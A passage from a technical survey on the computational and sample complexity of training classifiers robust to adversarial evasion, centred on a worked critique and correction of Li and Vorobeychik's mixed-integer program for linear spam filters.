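Every coordinate of the original input is ½, and the radius is also ½, so the attacker can move each coordinate anywhere between 0 and 1. Values above ½ count as true and the rest as false. The network labels the original input 0 whatever its parameters are, and labels every other input 1 if that input makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. An attack is a choice of $q$ that makes $R$ true, and a robust parameter setting is a $p$ for which no such $q$ exists.

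Two formulas with one variable of each kind illustrate both outcomes:

| Formula | Attacks if $p$ is false | Attacks if $p$ is true | Robust setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ($p$ or $q$) and ($p$ or not $q$) | none | $q$ true, $q$ false | $p$ false |
| ($p$ or $q$) and (not $p$ or not $q$) | $q$ true | $q$ false | none |

In the second formula, each parameter setting is vulnerable to a different attack. Showing that no robust setting exists therefore requires finding an attack on each of the $2^k$ settings of the $k$ parameters.

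*Why ReLU?* (2026) proves that training deep piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete even without an attacker, in a model of computation that counts the bits in every number. Requiring robustness moves the problem to a higher complexity class.

### What the theorem leaves open

Marro and Lombardi chose their networks to encode logic formulas, whether or not training would ever produce them. Like other hardness proofs, theirs concerns the worst case and sets no particular limit on the number of features. They note that average-case results would need assumptions about the data.

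The validity rule matters more than it might seem. The problem has no accuracy requirement, and a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. In the proof, the rule excludes this way out by allowing only parameters of 0 or 1 in a network built around the formula. (The printed condition reads "if the parameters are valid, then the network is robust", which any invalid setting satisfies automatically. The proof itself uses "and".)

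Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap in complexity helps explain why researchers so often break new defences. Their examples include defensive distillation and several detectors for adversarial examples. They also point out that logic problems with two alternating quantifiers are much harder in practice than those with one. However, they note that attackers have other advantages. An attacker can study the finished model and concentrate on one input at a time, while a defence must protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. These advantages could produce the same pattern even if the two problems were equally hard, so the broken defences are weak evidence for the complexity explanation.

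They also describe how to get around this gap by checking robustness when the classifier is in use. Their proof of concept, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack succeeds within a radius $\varepsilon$. If an attacker has moved an input by at most $\varepsilon$ and changed its label, the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered version and has a different label, so Counter-Attack flags the altered version. This requires solving an NP-hard problem for every input, but it doesn't require a search over classifiers. The drawback is that Counter-Attack also flags genuine inputs close to the decision boundary.

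### Bilevel programs

Results on bilevel programs help show when the second quantifier makes a problem harder. If both levels are linear programs with continuous variables, the decision problem is NP-hard but still in NP, according to *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020). It stays in NP because the follower's problem is a linear program, so one can check the follower's response in polynomial time. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the leader controls only one variable.

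Jeroslow proved that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if the variables are binary. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, extended this to variables that can be any whole number. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) proves $\Sigma_2^P$-hardness even without whole-number variables, when both objectives are polynomials of degree at most five and the follower only has to keep continuous variables within a box.

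Assuming a worst-case attacker doesn't remove the difficulty in general. *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (2026) cites results showing that bilevel problems can remain $\Sigma_2^P$-hard when the two players have exactly opposite objectives. It also concludes that a $\Sigma_2^P$-hard problem has no equivalent single-level MILP of polynomial size unless NP = $\Sigma_2^P$. An equivalent MILP for such a problem is therefore likely to be very large.

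But Li and Vorobeychik's linear spam filter is on the easier side of this divide, at least when costs are equal and additive. Given any proposed weights, a computer can find every attacker's optimal response by sorting and then add up the losses. Deciding whether some $w$ has an adversarial risk of at most a given level is therefore in NP, provided that weights with a moderate number of digits suffice. The same is true when costs are unequal but are small whole numbers, because a computer can then find the optimal responses with the knapsack table. So the difficulty of training a linear filter exactly has to come from how the attackers' responses vary with the weights, since the $\Sigma_2^P$ results don't explain it.

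### Small changes in the weights and large changes in the loss

Consider a filter with two words and a fixed threshold,

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - 1$$

which labels an email malicious if $f$ is above 0. A spammer's ideal email contains both words. Removing word 1 costs 1, removing word 2 costs 1.2, and the spammer's budget is 1.1.

At $w = (1, 1)$ the ideal email scores 1. Removing word 1 lowers the score to 0, which is enough to get through, so the spammer removes it and the hinge loss is 1. At $w = (0.99, 1.01)$ the ideal email still scores 1, but removing word 1 now leaves a score of 0.01, which the filter blocks. Removing word 2 would work but costs too much. The spammer therefore sends the ideal email, so moving 0.01 of weight from word 1 to word 2 has reduced the loss from 1 to 0.

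The jump happens because this attacker alters an email only if the change gets it past the filter. A worst-case attacker with the same budget would remove word 1 in both cases, because that lowers the score. The loss would then change only from 1 to 0.99.

Now add a benign email that contains only word 2, and let the weights vary along the line $w = (1 - t,\, 1 + t)$:

| $t$ | Loss on the spam email | Loss on the benign email | Total |
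| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2 |

A gradient method starting at $t = 0.10$ decreases $t$ because that lowers the total. The slope is constant until $t = 0$, so it doesn't indicate that the total will double there. Beyond the jump, the total is flat at 2, so the method has no slope to follow back. No point on this line minimises the total, which gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it.

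The number of jumps grows with the number of features. The attackers' responses can change only when some email's label changes, so each possible email contributes a boundary in the space of weights, consisting of the weights that put its score exactly on the threshold. Between boundaries the responses stay fixed (ties aside), and linear programming can find the best weights within each region.

Training is difficult because the number of regions may be huge. With 10 binary features there are 1,024 possible emails, and if the threshold is zero, a standard counting formula gives an upper limit of just under $10^{22}$ regions. As the number of features $n$ grows, this limit increases almost as fast as $2^{n^2}$, whereas the number of emails is only $2^n$. The number of regions that matter may be lower, because the learner can ignore the boundaries of emails that no spammer in the training set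 can send. A good solver will also discard most regions without examining them. Still, with 10 features an attacker can easily try every email, while a learner may already be unable to try every region.

### Strategic classification

The jumps also occur in a neighbouring field, where *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who change their details to get a better decision. For example, parents might fill their homes with unread books because a school uses the number of books to predict success. In the model, being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 to an applicant, who therefore moves to the acceptable profile with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. The learner wants to accept the applicants who deserved it before they changed anything. Unlike in the spam model, deserving applicants can change their details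 too.

Hardt and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a classifier whose accuracy is within $1/|X|^{\eta}$ of the best possible, where $|X|$ is the size of the population and $\eta$ is any positive constant. This holds even if the learner knows every applicant's correct label and the cost of moving is a metric (the same in both directions, with no savings from detours). The learner may choose any labelling of the population, not just a linear one, and the proof uses a specially constructed metric, so the result doesn't settle the case of linear filters with costs that add up over words. The proof also measures the size of the problem by the number of people, whereas a spam filter with $n$ features faces up to $2^n$ different emails.

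Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for what they call separable costs, where applicants pay only for the net increase in a single quantity. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going back is free. The learner then only has to choose a threshold for that quantity, and with $m$ examples there are at most $m + 1$ thresholds to try. The additive costs of the spam model aren't separable, because replacing a word has a cost and so does changing it back.

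*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) comes closer to the linear case. It proves NP-hardness by reduction from the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the hard instances, the optimal weights all have the same size, and their signs show which group each number belongs to. The people represented by the data points all want the positive label, but they value it at 1, 2 or 4, so the proof relies on people having different stakes.

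Finding a local optimum instead of a global one may also be intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a local optimum in strategic classification is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of local search problems in which each improving step is easy to find, but reaching a local optimum may take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in PLS.

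### Robust linear classifiers

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies how to learn linear classifiers, or halfspaces, against a worst-case attacker who changes continuous features. If some halfspace classifies every example correctly even under attack, polynomial-time algorithms can find one. If none does, for instance because some labels are wrong, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors under attack is intractable. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relax the problem by accepting slightly more errors than the minimum and measuring them against a slightly weaker attacker.

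Even then, the running time depends heavily on the attack radius $\gamma$, measured on a scale where inputs have length at most 1. If the attacker can change each of $n$ features by up to $\gamma$, the algorithm takes $n^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ time. It repeatedly picks a misclassified example at random and passes it to a simpler learner, which works only if every example it receives is correctly labelled. The simpler learner may need about $(\log n)/\gamma^2$ examples, so the algorithm must pick that many correctly labelled examples in a row, and it starts again when it fails. The expected number of restarts is exponential in the number of examples needed, which puts $1/\gamma^2$ in the exponent of the running time.

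For $\gamma = 0.1$, $1/\gamma^2$ is 100, so the guarantee is polynomial in $n$ but useless in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that one can't do much better, under four assumptions:

- The algorithm must output a halfspace.
- It must work for any distribution of data, including wrong labels.
- The weaker attacker's radius is only slightly smaller than $\gamma$.
- The Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which roughly means that no subexponential algorithm can approximate 3-SAT arbitrarily well.

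If $\gamma$ instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the time is $2^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ times a polynomial in $n$, and the number of features matters much less. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had already shown that the exponential factor is nearly unavoidable here too.

These results concern minimising the number of errors, which is hard for halfspaces with noisy labels even without an attacker. They don't apply to minimising the hinge loss, which is convex for a linear classifier under a worst-case attacker.

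Requiring robustness can also make an easy learning problem hard. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) start with any rule that is computationally hard to learn from examples. They copy each bit of the input $2k + 1$ times and add one more bit containing the correct label. An ordinary learner can read the last bit. An attacker who can flip $k$ bits can make the last bit useless, but can't change the majority in any group of copies. A robust learner therefore has to learn the hard rule from the copies.

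### How much data robust learning needs

A learner with unlimited computing power could still fail for lack of data. Gourdeau and colleagues give a simple example with binary features. Suppose the rule for spam is either "contains 'free'" or "contains 'prize'", and the two words always occur together in the data. The learner can't work out which rule is right from any number of examples. This doesn't affect ordinary accuracy, but an attacker who removes one of the words creates an email on which the rules disagree. Any classifier's error under attack is therefore at least one half for one of the two rules. Generalising this argument, they prove that no non-trivial class of rules is robustly learnable for every distribution of data, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

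They then make the data as well behaved as possible, with every combination of words equally likely, and consider monotone conjunctions, which are among the simplest rules in learning theory. Such a rule labels an email positive if it contains every word on some list. A learner can tolerate on the order of $\log n$ flips with a polynomial number of examples, and this also holds for any distribution in which flipping one bit changes an email's probability by at most a constant factor. If the number of flips grows faster than $\log n$, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

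Suppose two rules each label an email positive exactly when it contains all 40 words on a list, and the two lists have no word in common. A random email contains all the words on a given list with probability $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. A million examples will almost certainly all be negative under both rules, so the learner cannot tell which is correct. About half of all emails already contain at least 20 words from the second list, so an attacker with 20 flips can add the rest and produce an email that is positive under the second rule and almost certainly negative under the first.

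*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) later proves that the number of examples needed to learn monotone conjunctions robustly must grow exponentially with the number of flips the attacker can make. The bound also applies to any larger class that contains the monotone conjunctions, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists linear classifiers among these. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number of examples proportional to $n$, and robust learning needs more than that once the attacker can make more than $\log\sqrt{n}$ flips. For 2,000 features, this threshold is between 5 and 6 flips if the logarithm is to base 2. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't give an exact limit for any particular filter.

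This limit does not apply to a learner that can ask for the labels of made-up emails. The learner can start with an email containing every word, delete one word at a time, and see which deletions change the label. This identifies a monotone conjunction exactly, using $n$ questions.

The obstacle also depends on what counts as an error. Gourdeau and colleagues compare the classifier's label for the altered email with the true rule's label for the same altered email. Li and Vorobeychik's definition of adversarial risk keeps the original email's label, so spam remains spam however many words the sender removes. Under that definition, learning a robust halfspace takes essentially no more examples than learning an ordinary one, according to work that Diakonikolas and colleagues summarise. For a linear spam filter like Li and Vorobeychik's, a shortage of data is therefore probably a smaller problem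 than the computation.

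## The mixed-integer formulation and how its size grows

Li and Vorobeychik's method puts the learner's choice of weights and every attacker's response into a single mixed-integer linear program and uses a standard solver to solve it, rather than visiting the regions of weight space one by one. They call it the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model, or SMA, because one learner moves first and many attackers, one for each malicious training email, then respond independently. The classifier must be linear, and the regularisation term must be the sum of the absolute weights.

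### Two models of the attacker

In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik adapted SMA to two kinds of attacker. One is the cost-minimising attacker with budget $B$ from the worked examples, a model they call cost minimisation with budget constraint (CMBC). In the main 2014 experiments, this attacker could send 5 or 10 test emails, far fewer than Lowd and Meek's attackers typically needed.

The other model, balancing evasion cost and success (BECS), has no budget. This attacker benefits from a lower score, but only once the email gets through, and weighs that benefit against the cost of the changes:

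$$\min_{x'} \; \min(0, f(x')) + c(x', x)$$

This objective is non-convex, so Li and Vorobeychik minimise $f(x') + c(x', x)$ instead. If the filter would still block the result, the attacker sends the ideal email.

For a linear filter with additive costs, this simplified problem is easy to solve. The attacker changes feature $j$ exactly when the gain $g_j$ is greater than the price $a_j$, which can be checked without sorting or solving a knapsack problem. With the earlier three-word filter $w = (2, 1, -2)$ and a price of 0.5 per change, both spammers send an email that contains only "meeting", which scores −2. The total hinge loss is 6, more than the worst-case attacker caused with a budget of 2.

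However, the simplification can give the wrong answer. If each change has a cost of 1.5, the sender of "free" still makes two changes, because each has a gain of 2. The changes cost 3 in total and bring the score to −2, so the original objective is 1, when doing nothing would have given 0. Li and Vorobeychik claim that, in the convex case, their procedure returns the ideal email whenever no evasion is worth its cost. But the lemma behind this claim covers only cases where evading is worthwhile. The mistake makes the modelled attacker evade when it shouldn't, which errs on the side of caution. Checking that $f(x') + c(x', x)$ is negative before sending would fix it.

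### Costs when words have substitutes

The cost function that Li and Vorobeychik proposed in 2014 for swaps such as "cash" for "money" gives each feature $j$ a class $F_j$ of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or misspellings. The cost is

$$c(x', x) = \sum_j \; \min_{h \in F_j,\; x'_h \ne x_h} a_j \lvert x'_h - x_j \rvert$$

For each feature, the formula compares the feature's old value with the new values of the members of its class that have changed. Suppose the class consists of "money" and "cash", both prices are 1, and the ideal email contains only "money".

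| Change | Additive cost | Cost with substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| delete "money" | 1 | 1 |
| replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 0 |

Swaps within a class don't count towards the budget. If the filter gives "money" a weight of 3 and "cash" a weight of 0.5, replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by 2.5. A single "cash" can also replace both "money" and "funds" without using any of the budget. Li's later slides, *Secure Learning in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of a weight-loss advert with five altered words, including "claerance" for "clearance".

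The obvious way to make SMA tractable is to reduce the number of features by keeping only the most informative words. Li and Vorobeychik trained several types of filter on between 5 and 1,000 words from the Enron emails, choosing the words whose frequencies differed most between spam and other email. The filters tended to need more words to reach their lowest error under attack than without one. Li and Vorobeychik argue that spammers can replace words the filter checks with substitutes it has dropped.

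One reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS saw no such shift in most of the plots. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the curves were nearly flat, that they had taken the smallest number of words that minimised the error, and that they weren't claiming the effect was universal. The evidence for the shift is therefore suggestive at best.

They also tried replacing each class with a single feature that records whether any of its members is present, which reduces $n$ without leaving any substitutes unmonitored. This approach often beat two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's method on the Enron data, but did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam data.

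SMA can use the cost function with substitutes even though it isn't additive, because SMA doesn't rely on the structure of the costs. It lists the possible emails and looks up each attacker's cost for each one. This lets it handle almost any cost function, but also makes it grow so large.

### The program

For the CMBC attacker, the program uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
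| $T_k$ | the $k$-th email on the list of possible attacks | known |
| $c_{ik}$ | the cost to attacker $i$ of sending $T_k$ | known |
| $\tilde{x}_{ik}$ | $T_k$ if $c_{ik} \le B$, otherwise the ideal email $x_i$ | known |
| $w_j$ | the weight of feature $j$ | any number |
| $z_{ik}$ | 1 if attacker $i$ chooses $T_k$ | 0 or 1 |
| $r_k$ | 1 if the filter labels $T_k$ benign | 0 or 1 |
| $m_{ikj}$ | the product $z_{ik} w_j$ | any number |
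| $e_i$ | the score of the email that attacker $i$ sends | any number |

The version below corrects several errors in the published ones. The learner minimises

$$\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} \max(0,\, 1 + w \cdot x_i) + \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} \max(0,\, 1 - e_i) + \delta \lVert w \rVert_1$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1) && \textstyle\sum_k z_{ik} = 1 \\
&(2) && z_{ik} \le r_k \\
&(3) && \textstyle\sum_k z_{ik} c_{ik} \le c_{ik'} + M(1 - r_{k'}) \quad \text{for every } k' \\
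&(4) && \varepsilon - M r_k \le w \cdot T_k \le M(1 - r_k) \\
&(5) && e_i = \textstyle\sum_k \sum_j m_{ikj}\, \tilde{x}_{ikj} \\
&(6) && -M z_{ik} \le m_{ikj} \le M z_{ik} \\
&(7) && w_j - M(1 - z_{ik}) \le m_{ikj} \le w_j + M(1 - z_{ik})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $M$ is a large constant and $\varepsilon$ a small one. Constraints (1) and (2) make each attacker choose exactly one email, which must get past the filter. Constraint (3) makes that choice optimal. If $T_{k'}$ gets through, then $r_{k'} = 1$, the last term disappears, and the chosen email's cost can't exceed that of $T_{k'}$. If the filter blocks $T_{k'}$, the term $M$ makes the right-hand side so large that the constraint has no effect.

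Constraint (4) links $r_k$ to the weights. When $r_k = 1$, the score of $T_k$ can be at most 0, and when $r_k = 0$, it must be at least $\varepsilon$. The empty email always scores 0, so including it in the list ensures that every attacker has an email to choose. If the chosen email is over budget, $\tilde{x}_{ik}$ is the ideal email instead.

The score $e_i$ depends on the product of two unknowns, the attacker's choice $z_{ik}$ and the weight $w_j$, but a linear program can't include products of unknowns. Constraints (6) and (7), called McCormick inequalities, are a standard way to replace the product with a single variable, $m_{ikj}$. Constraint (6) forces $m_{ikj}$ to be 0 when $z_{ik} = 0$, and constraint (7) forces it to equal $w_j$ when $z_{ik} = 1$, so it matches the product as long as no weight is larger than $M$ in absolute value.

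The hinge loss is easier to make linear. The program replaces $\max(0, 1 - e_i)$ with a variable that must be at least 0 and at least $1 - e_i$, and minimisation pushes that variable down to the larger of these two bounds. The same approach works for absolute values.

If two evasions have the same cost, the solver picks the one that is better for the learner, which is the opposite of Benfield and colleagues' rule.

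### Errors in the published versions

The 2018 program reverses the hinge losses, using $1 - w \cdot x_i$ for benign emails and $1 + e_i$ for malicious ones, although the paper defines positive scores as malicious. The program also reverses the constraint on $r_k$, so that $r_k = 1$ marks the emails that the filter blocks. If $w$ stands for the negatives of the weights, the two reversals cancel out for the CMBC attacker, but not for the BECS attacker, who would then be trying to look as malicious as possible.

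A more serious problem is that the 2018 program has nothing like constraint (2). Without it, the solver can assign the attacker an email that the filter blocks, as long as its cost is no higher than that of the best real evasion. Because the solver minimises the loss, it will pick the ideal email, which has zero cost. For example, with a budget of 1, the filter $(2, 1, -2)$ would appear to have an adversarial risk of 0 instead of 1. When the list includes every email, the minimum of this program is never higher than that of ordinary training.

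The program printed in 2014 also leaves out constraint (3), although the text describes it. Li's slides reprint this program with the same signs and omissions. The full program was added late to the 2014 paper, after a reviewer asked for it, which may explain the mistakes. These mistakes don't necessarily affect the experiments. SMA made far fewer errors under attack than an ordinary linear classifier, which would be surprising if the code had left out the attackers.

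The published constraint on $r_k$ also has no $\varepsilon$, so an email that scores exactly 0 can count as either blocked or benign. In the earlier two-word example, the solver could treat the email on the boundary at $t = 0$ as blocked and report a loss of 1 for a filter whose actual loss is 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best filter is at $t = 0.01$, with a loss of 1.01.

### Counting the variables

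With 100 attackers and a list of all $2^n$ emails, the program has $100 \times 2^n$ choice variables $z_{ik}$ and $n$ times as many products $m_{ikj}$:

| Features | Possible emails | Choice variables | Products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 1.0 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 105 million | 2.1 billion |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 3.2 trillion |

At 30 features, storing a single 8-byte number for each product would take about 26 terabytes, before the solver did any work.

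In their published NeurIPS reply to a reviewer who asked for a complexity analysis, Li and Vorobeychik wrote that the program has on the order of $m \times 2^n$ constraints, where $m$ is the number of malicious emails. They added that it was unsolvable in reasonable time except for "toy instances". Their count fits constraint (3), which appears once for every attacker and every email. The McCormick inequalities add another factor of $n$.

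The products are avoidable for the CMBC attacker. The learner's loss falls as $e_i$ rises, so it is enough to stop $e_i$ from being too high, using one constraint for each choice variable:

$$e_i \le w \cdot \tilde{x}_{ik} + M(1 - z_{ik})$$

This removes all 3.2 trillion products at 30 features, but it leaves the 107 billion choice variables.

With 10 features, the program allows about $10^{301}$ ways to assign one of the 1,024 emails to each of 100 attackers. No filter could produce almost all of these assignments, because each attacker's choice is fixed within a region of weight space and there are fewer than $10^{22}$ regions. A solver that can't rule out the impossible assignments early will waste time on them.

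### Grouping the attackers

Li and Vorobeychik make the program smaller in two ways. One is to group the malicious emails into 100 clusters and replace each cluster with a single attacker whose ideal email is the cluster's average.

The reduction from clustering is small compared with the growth in $2^n$. The Enron training sets contained 3,172 emails, half of them spam, so clustering reduces 1,586 attackers to 100, a factor of about 16. Adding four features multiplies the list of emails by 16 and cancels the reduction. The Ling-spam training sets contained only about 193 spam emails, so one extra feature, which doubles the list, more than cancels the reduction.

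Clustering also changes the problem. The average of several lists of zeros and ones usually contains fractions, so no one could send the representative attacker's ideal email. Averaging the two spam emails in the three-word example gives $(1, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$, an email with "free" and half of "prize". The representative needs at least 1.5 word changes to evade the filter $(2, 1, -2)$, while the two actual spammers need 1 and 2.

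| Budget | Loss with separate attackers | Loss with one representative, counted twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

So the clustered program can underestimate or overestimate the adversarial risk. The published objective gives every representative the same weight as a single benign email, however many emails its cluster contains, which underweights missed spam. The 2014 version has a parameter $\alpha$ that can compensate for this on average, but not for differences in cluster size.

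The clustering used ordinary Euclidean distance, which doesn't account for substitutes, so an email with "money" and one with "cash" may end up in different clusters even though a spammer can freely swap the two words. A reviewer suspected that the clustering worked because the data contained few distinct attackers, and Li and Vorobeychik agreed. More varied spam might need more clusters.

In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik reported that 80 to 100 clusters gave "near-optimal" performance and saved a lot of time. They based "near-optimal" on SMA's error rate with different numbers of clusters. The comparison is good evidence that finer clustering wouldn't have helped much on their data, but the finer versions share SMA's other approximations, so it doesn't show how far the filters were from the true optimum.

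### Adding attacks as they are needed

The other remedy is constraint generation, which starts with a few attacks and adds more only when the current filter is vulnerable to them. SMA works as follows:

1. Cluster the malicious emails and start with a few random attacks on the list.
2. Solve the MILP with the current list to get a filter.
3. Compute each representative attacker's best response to that filter.
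4. Add any new responses to the list and return to step 2. Stop if there are none.

The three-word example needs only two rounds if the attackers have a budget of 1 and there is no clustering. Suppose the list starts with only the empty email. The sender of "free" can send it within budget, but the sender of "free" and "prize" can't. The solver might then return the filter $(2, 0, -1)$, with an apparent loss of 1. But the second spammer can get through by deleting "free", so the true loss is 2. SMA adds the email containing only "prize" to the list and solves the program again.

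Blocking the new email requires a positive weight on "prize", which $(2, 1, -2)$ has. The apparent loss is again 1. The sender of "free" can still do no better than the empty email, and the other spammer has no evasion within budget, so SMA stops. The loss of 1 is the true minimum, and SMA has found it with only two of the eight possible emails on its list.

The savings are enormous if only a few rounds are necessary. But each round can add one attack for each of the 100 representatives, and every attack on the list is available to every representative. After ten rounds the list can contain 1,000 attacks, which means 100,000 choice variables, about as many as the complete program has with 10 features. With 2,000 features there would also be 200 million products. The solver also has to start again with a larger mixed-integer program in every round, whereas in many uses of constraint generation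 each round solves a linear program.

The formulation would be smaller if each attacker could choose only from attacks computed for that attacker. After ten rounds, it would have about 1,000 choice variables, though finding the same attacks would probably take more rounds.

In this method, only the number of possible emails limits the number of rounds. But after ten rounds, the size of the program hardly depends on $n$, apart from the products. The $2^n$ in the complete program therefore can't fully explain why SMA handled only 10 to 30 features, a range reported by Li and colleagues. Part of the explanation is probably that even the shortened programs are hard to solve.

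### The constant M

Both papers call $M$ a large constant without giving its value. Constraints (6) and (7) together require every weight to lie between $-M$ and $M$, so if $M$ is too small, the program excludes filters it should include.

This problem is well known in linear bilevel programming, where a common method replaces the follower's problem with its optimality conditions and linearises them with binary variables and a constant $M$. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that a large enough $M$ exists if the feasible set is bounded, but finding one can be difficult. *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (Pineda and Morales, 2018) shows by counterexample that the usual trial-and-error procedure can accept a value of $M$ that gives a suboptimal solution.

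The error can be large even on tiny problems. In *A New Computational Approach for Solving Linear Bilevel Programs* (2022), setting $M = 6$ in a minimisation problem gave an objective value of 1.75 when the true minimum was −3.25. Setting $M$ to 5 or 10 made some other test problems infeasible.

Checking whether a given $M$ is large enough is co-NP-complete, so it is about as hard as proving that an NP-complete problem has no solution. However, *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) points out that this doesn't rule out computing a valid $M$ efficiently, even if that $M$ is far larger than necessary.

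SMA is in exactly this position. If all the weights are 0, every email has a hinge loss of 1, so the total loss is the number of emails $N$. The best filter can't do worse, and its regularisation term alone is $\delta \lVert w \rVert_1$, so no weight or score can be larger than $N / \delta$ in absolute value. With 1,586 benign emails, 100 representative attackers and $\delta = 0.1$, a safe value for constraints (4), (6) and (7) is about 17,000. The weights in the worked examples are no larger than 2. (Constraint (3) can have its own, much smaller $M$, because it only needs to exceed the highest attack cost.)

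### Why a large M weakens the bounds

An unnecessarily large $M$ doesn't change the optimal solution, but it makes the solution much harder to find. The damage occurs when branch-and-bound lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. Suppose a word has a weight of 1 and an attacker's choice variable is ½. The product should be ½, but constraints (6) and (7) allow a range of values:

| $M$ | Lowest permitted product | Highest permitted product |
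| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −4 | 5 |
| 100 | −49 | 50 |

If $M$ is 100 and the attacker splits the choice equally between two emails that both contain this word, the word can contribute 100 to the score $e_i$ instead of 1. The hinge loss is then 0, as if the filter had caught the spam by a wide margin.

The loss from spam can therefore almost vanish in the fractional program. In the three-word example, the weights $(0, 0, -1)$ let every email through. Both benign emails score −1 and have no loss, while both spam emails should have a loss of 1. But in the fractional program, each spammer can split the choice between two emails containing "free", and the resulting products push both scores above 1. This gives a bound of 0, which is useless to the solver because losses are never negative. By the earlier argument about the empty email, no filter can get below 2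 when the budget is 2.

This already happens with $M = 2$, and a larger $M$ makes it harder to eliminate by branching. With $M = 1{,}000$, the attacker can put 0.999 of the choice on one email and 0.001 on another, and the score can still be 2 too high for each word the two emails share. If the solver rules out the second email by setting its variable to 0, the 0.001 can move to one of the many other emails on a list of 1,000 attacks. Solvers also accept values very close to whole numbers, typically within 0.00001. If $M$ is 100,000, that tolerance is enough to change a product by 1, and the solver may accept a solution whose reported loss is wrong.

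A smaller $M$ helps, and there are systematic ways to find one. *Tightening big Ms in Integer Programming Formulations for Support Vector Machines* (Baldomero-Naranjo, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía, 2024) studies a related problem without attackers, in which a linear classifier's loss is capped so that outliers don't dominate. It reduces $M$ by solving a series of easier continuous problems or by using Lagrangian relaxation, then solves the integer program exactly. Its methods compared well with existing ones. A similar approach might speed up SMA, though it wouldn't shorten the list of attacks.

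### Whether SMA is exact

The 2018 paper describes SMA as the first method to compute an optimal solution for these two attacker models with binary features, which is a stronger claim than "locally optimal", the term used in 2014. A complete, corrected program with every email on the list and a valid $M$ would be exact, apart from the margin $\varepsilon$. But the algorithm Li and Vorobeychik ran differs from that program in ways that affect the guarantee.

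Clustering is one such difference, because the optimum for 100 average attackers may not be the optimum for 1,586 real ones. Another is that the attacks are often computed only approximately, as Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge. For the CMBC attacker, they use a generalisation of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, starting from a random benign email. They credit the original algorithm with a factor-2 guarantee for weighted costs, though Lowd and Meek proved it only for equal costs. Even with the guarantee, if the best evasion costs 3 and the budget is 5, the algorithm may return one that costs 6. SMA would then treat the email as safe, and could stop even though its list lacks an attack within the budget.

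This approximation is unnecessary for a linear filter with additive costs, because exact attacks on it are fast to compute. The approximation may be harder to avoid when words have substitutes.

Even with exact attacks and no clustering, the stopping rule doesn't guarantee an optimal filter, because a cost-minimising attacker can do more harm with a shorter list. If the lowest-cost evasion is missing, the attacker may choose a higher-cost one that lands further past the boundary and causes a higher loss. The rule would guarantee an optimal filter against a worst-case attacker, because a shorter list can't make that attacker more harmful. The shortened program's minimum would then be a lower bound on the true minimum, and the current filter would achieve it once every best response to that filter is on the list.

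Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner can choose only between filters A and B, and that there is one spammer with a budget of 2 and two possible attacks:

| Attack | Cost | Loss against filter A | Loss against filter B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ | 1 | 1 | blocked |
| $q$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The spammer would use $p$ against A, for a loss of 1, and $q$ against B, for a loss of 2, so A is better. If the list starts with only $q$, the program assigns A a loss of 3 and chooses B. The best response to B is $q$, which is already on the list, so the algorithm stops. It never computes the best response to A, so it never corrects A's loss from 3 to 1.

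"Locally optimal" is a more accurate description of what the algorithm can achieve with exact attacks. A small enough change to the final weights doesn't affect which emails get through, as long as none scores exactly 0. The CMBC attackers' responses then stay the same, and the program calculates the loss correctly for all nearby filters. It can still misjudge a filter further away if the best attacks on that filter aren't on the list.

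## How many features exact methods have handled

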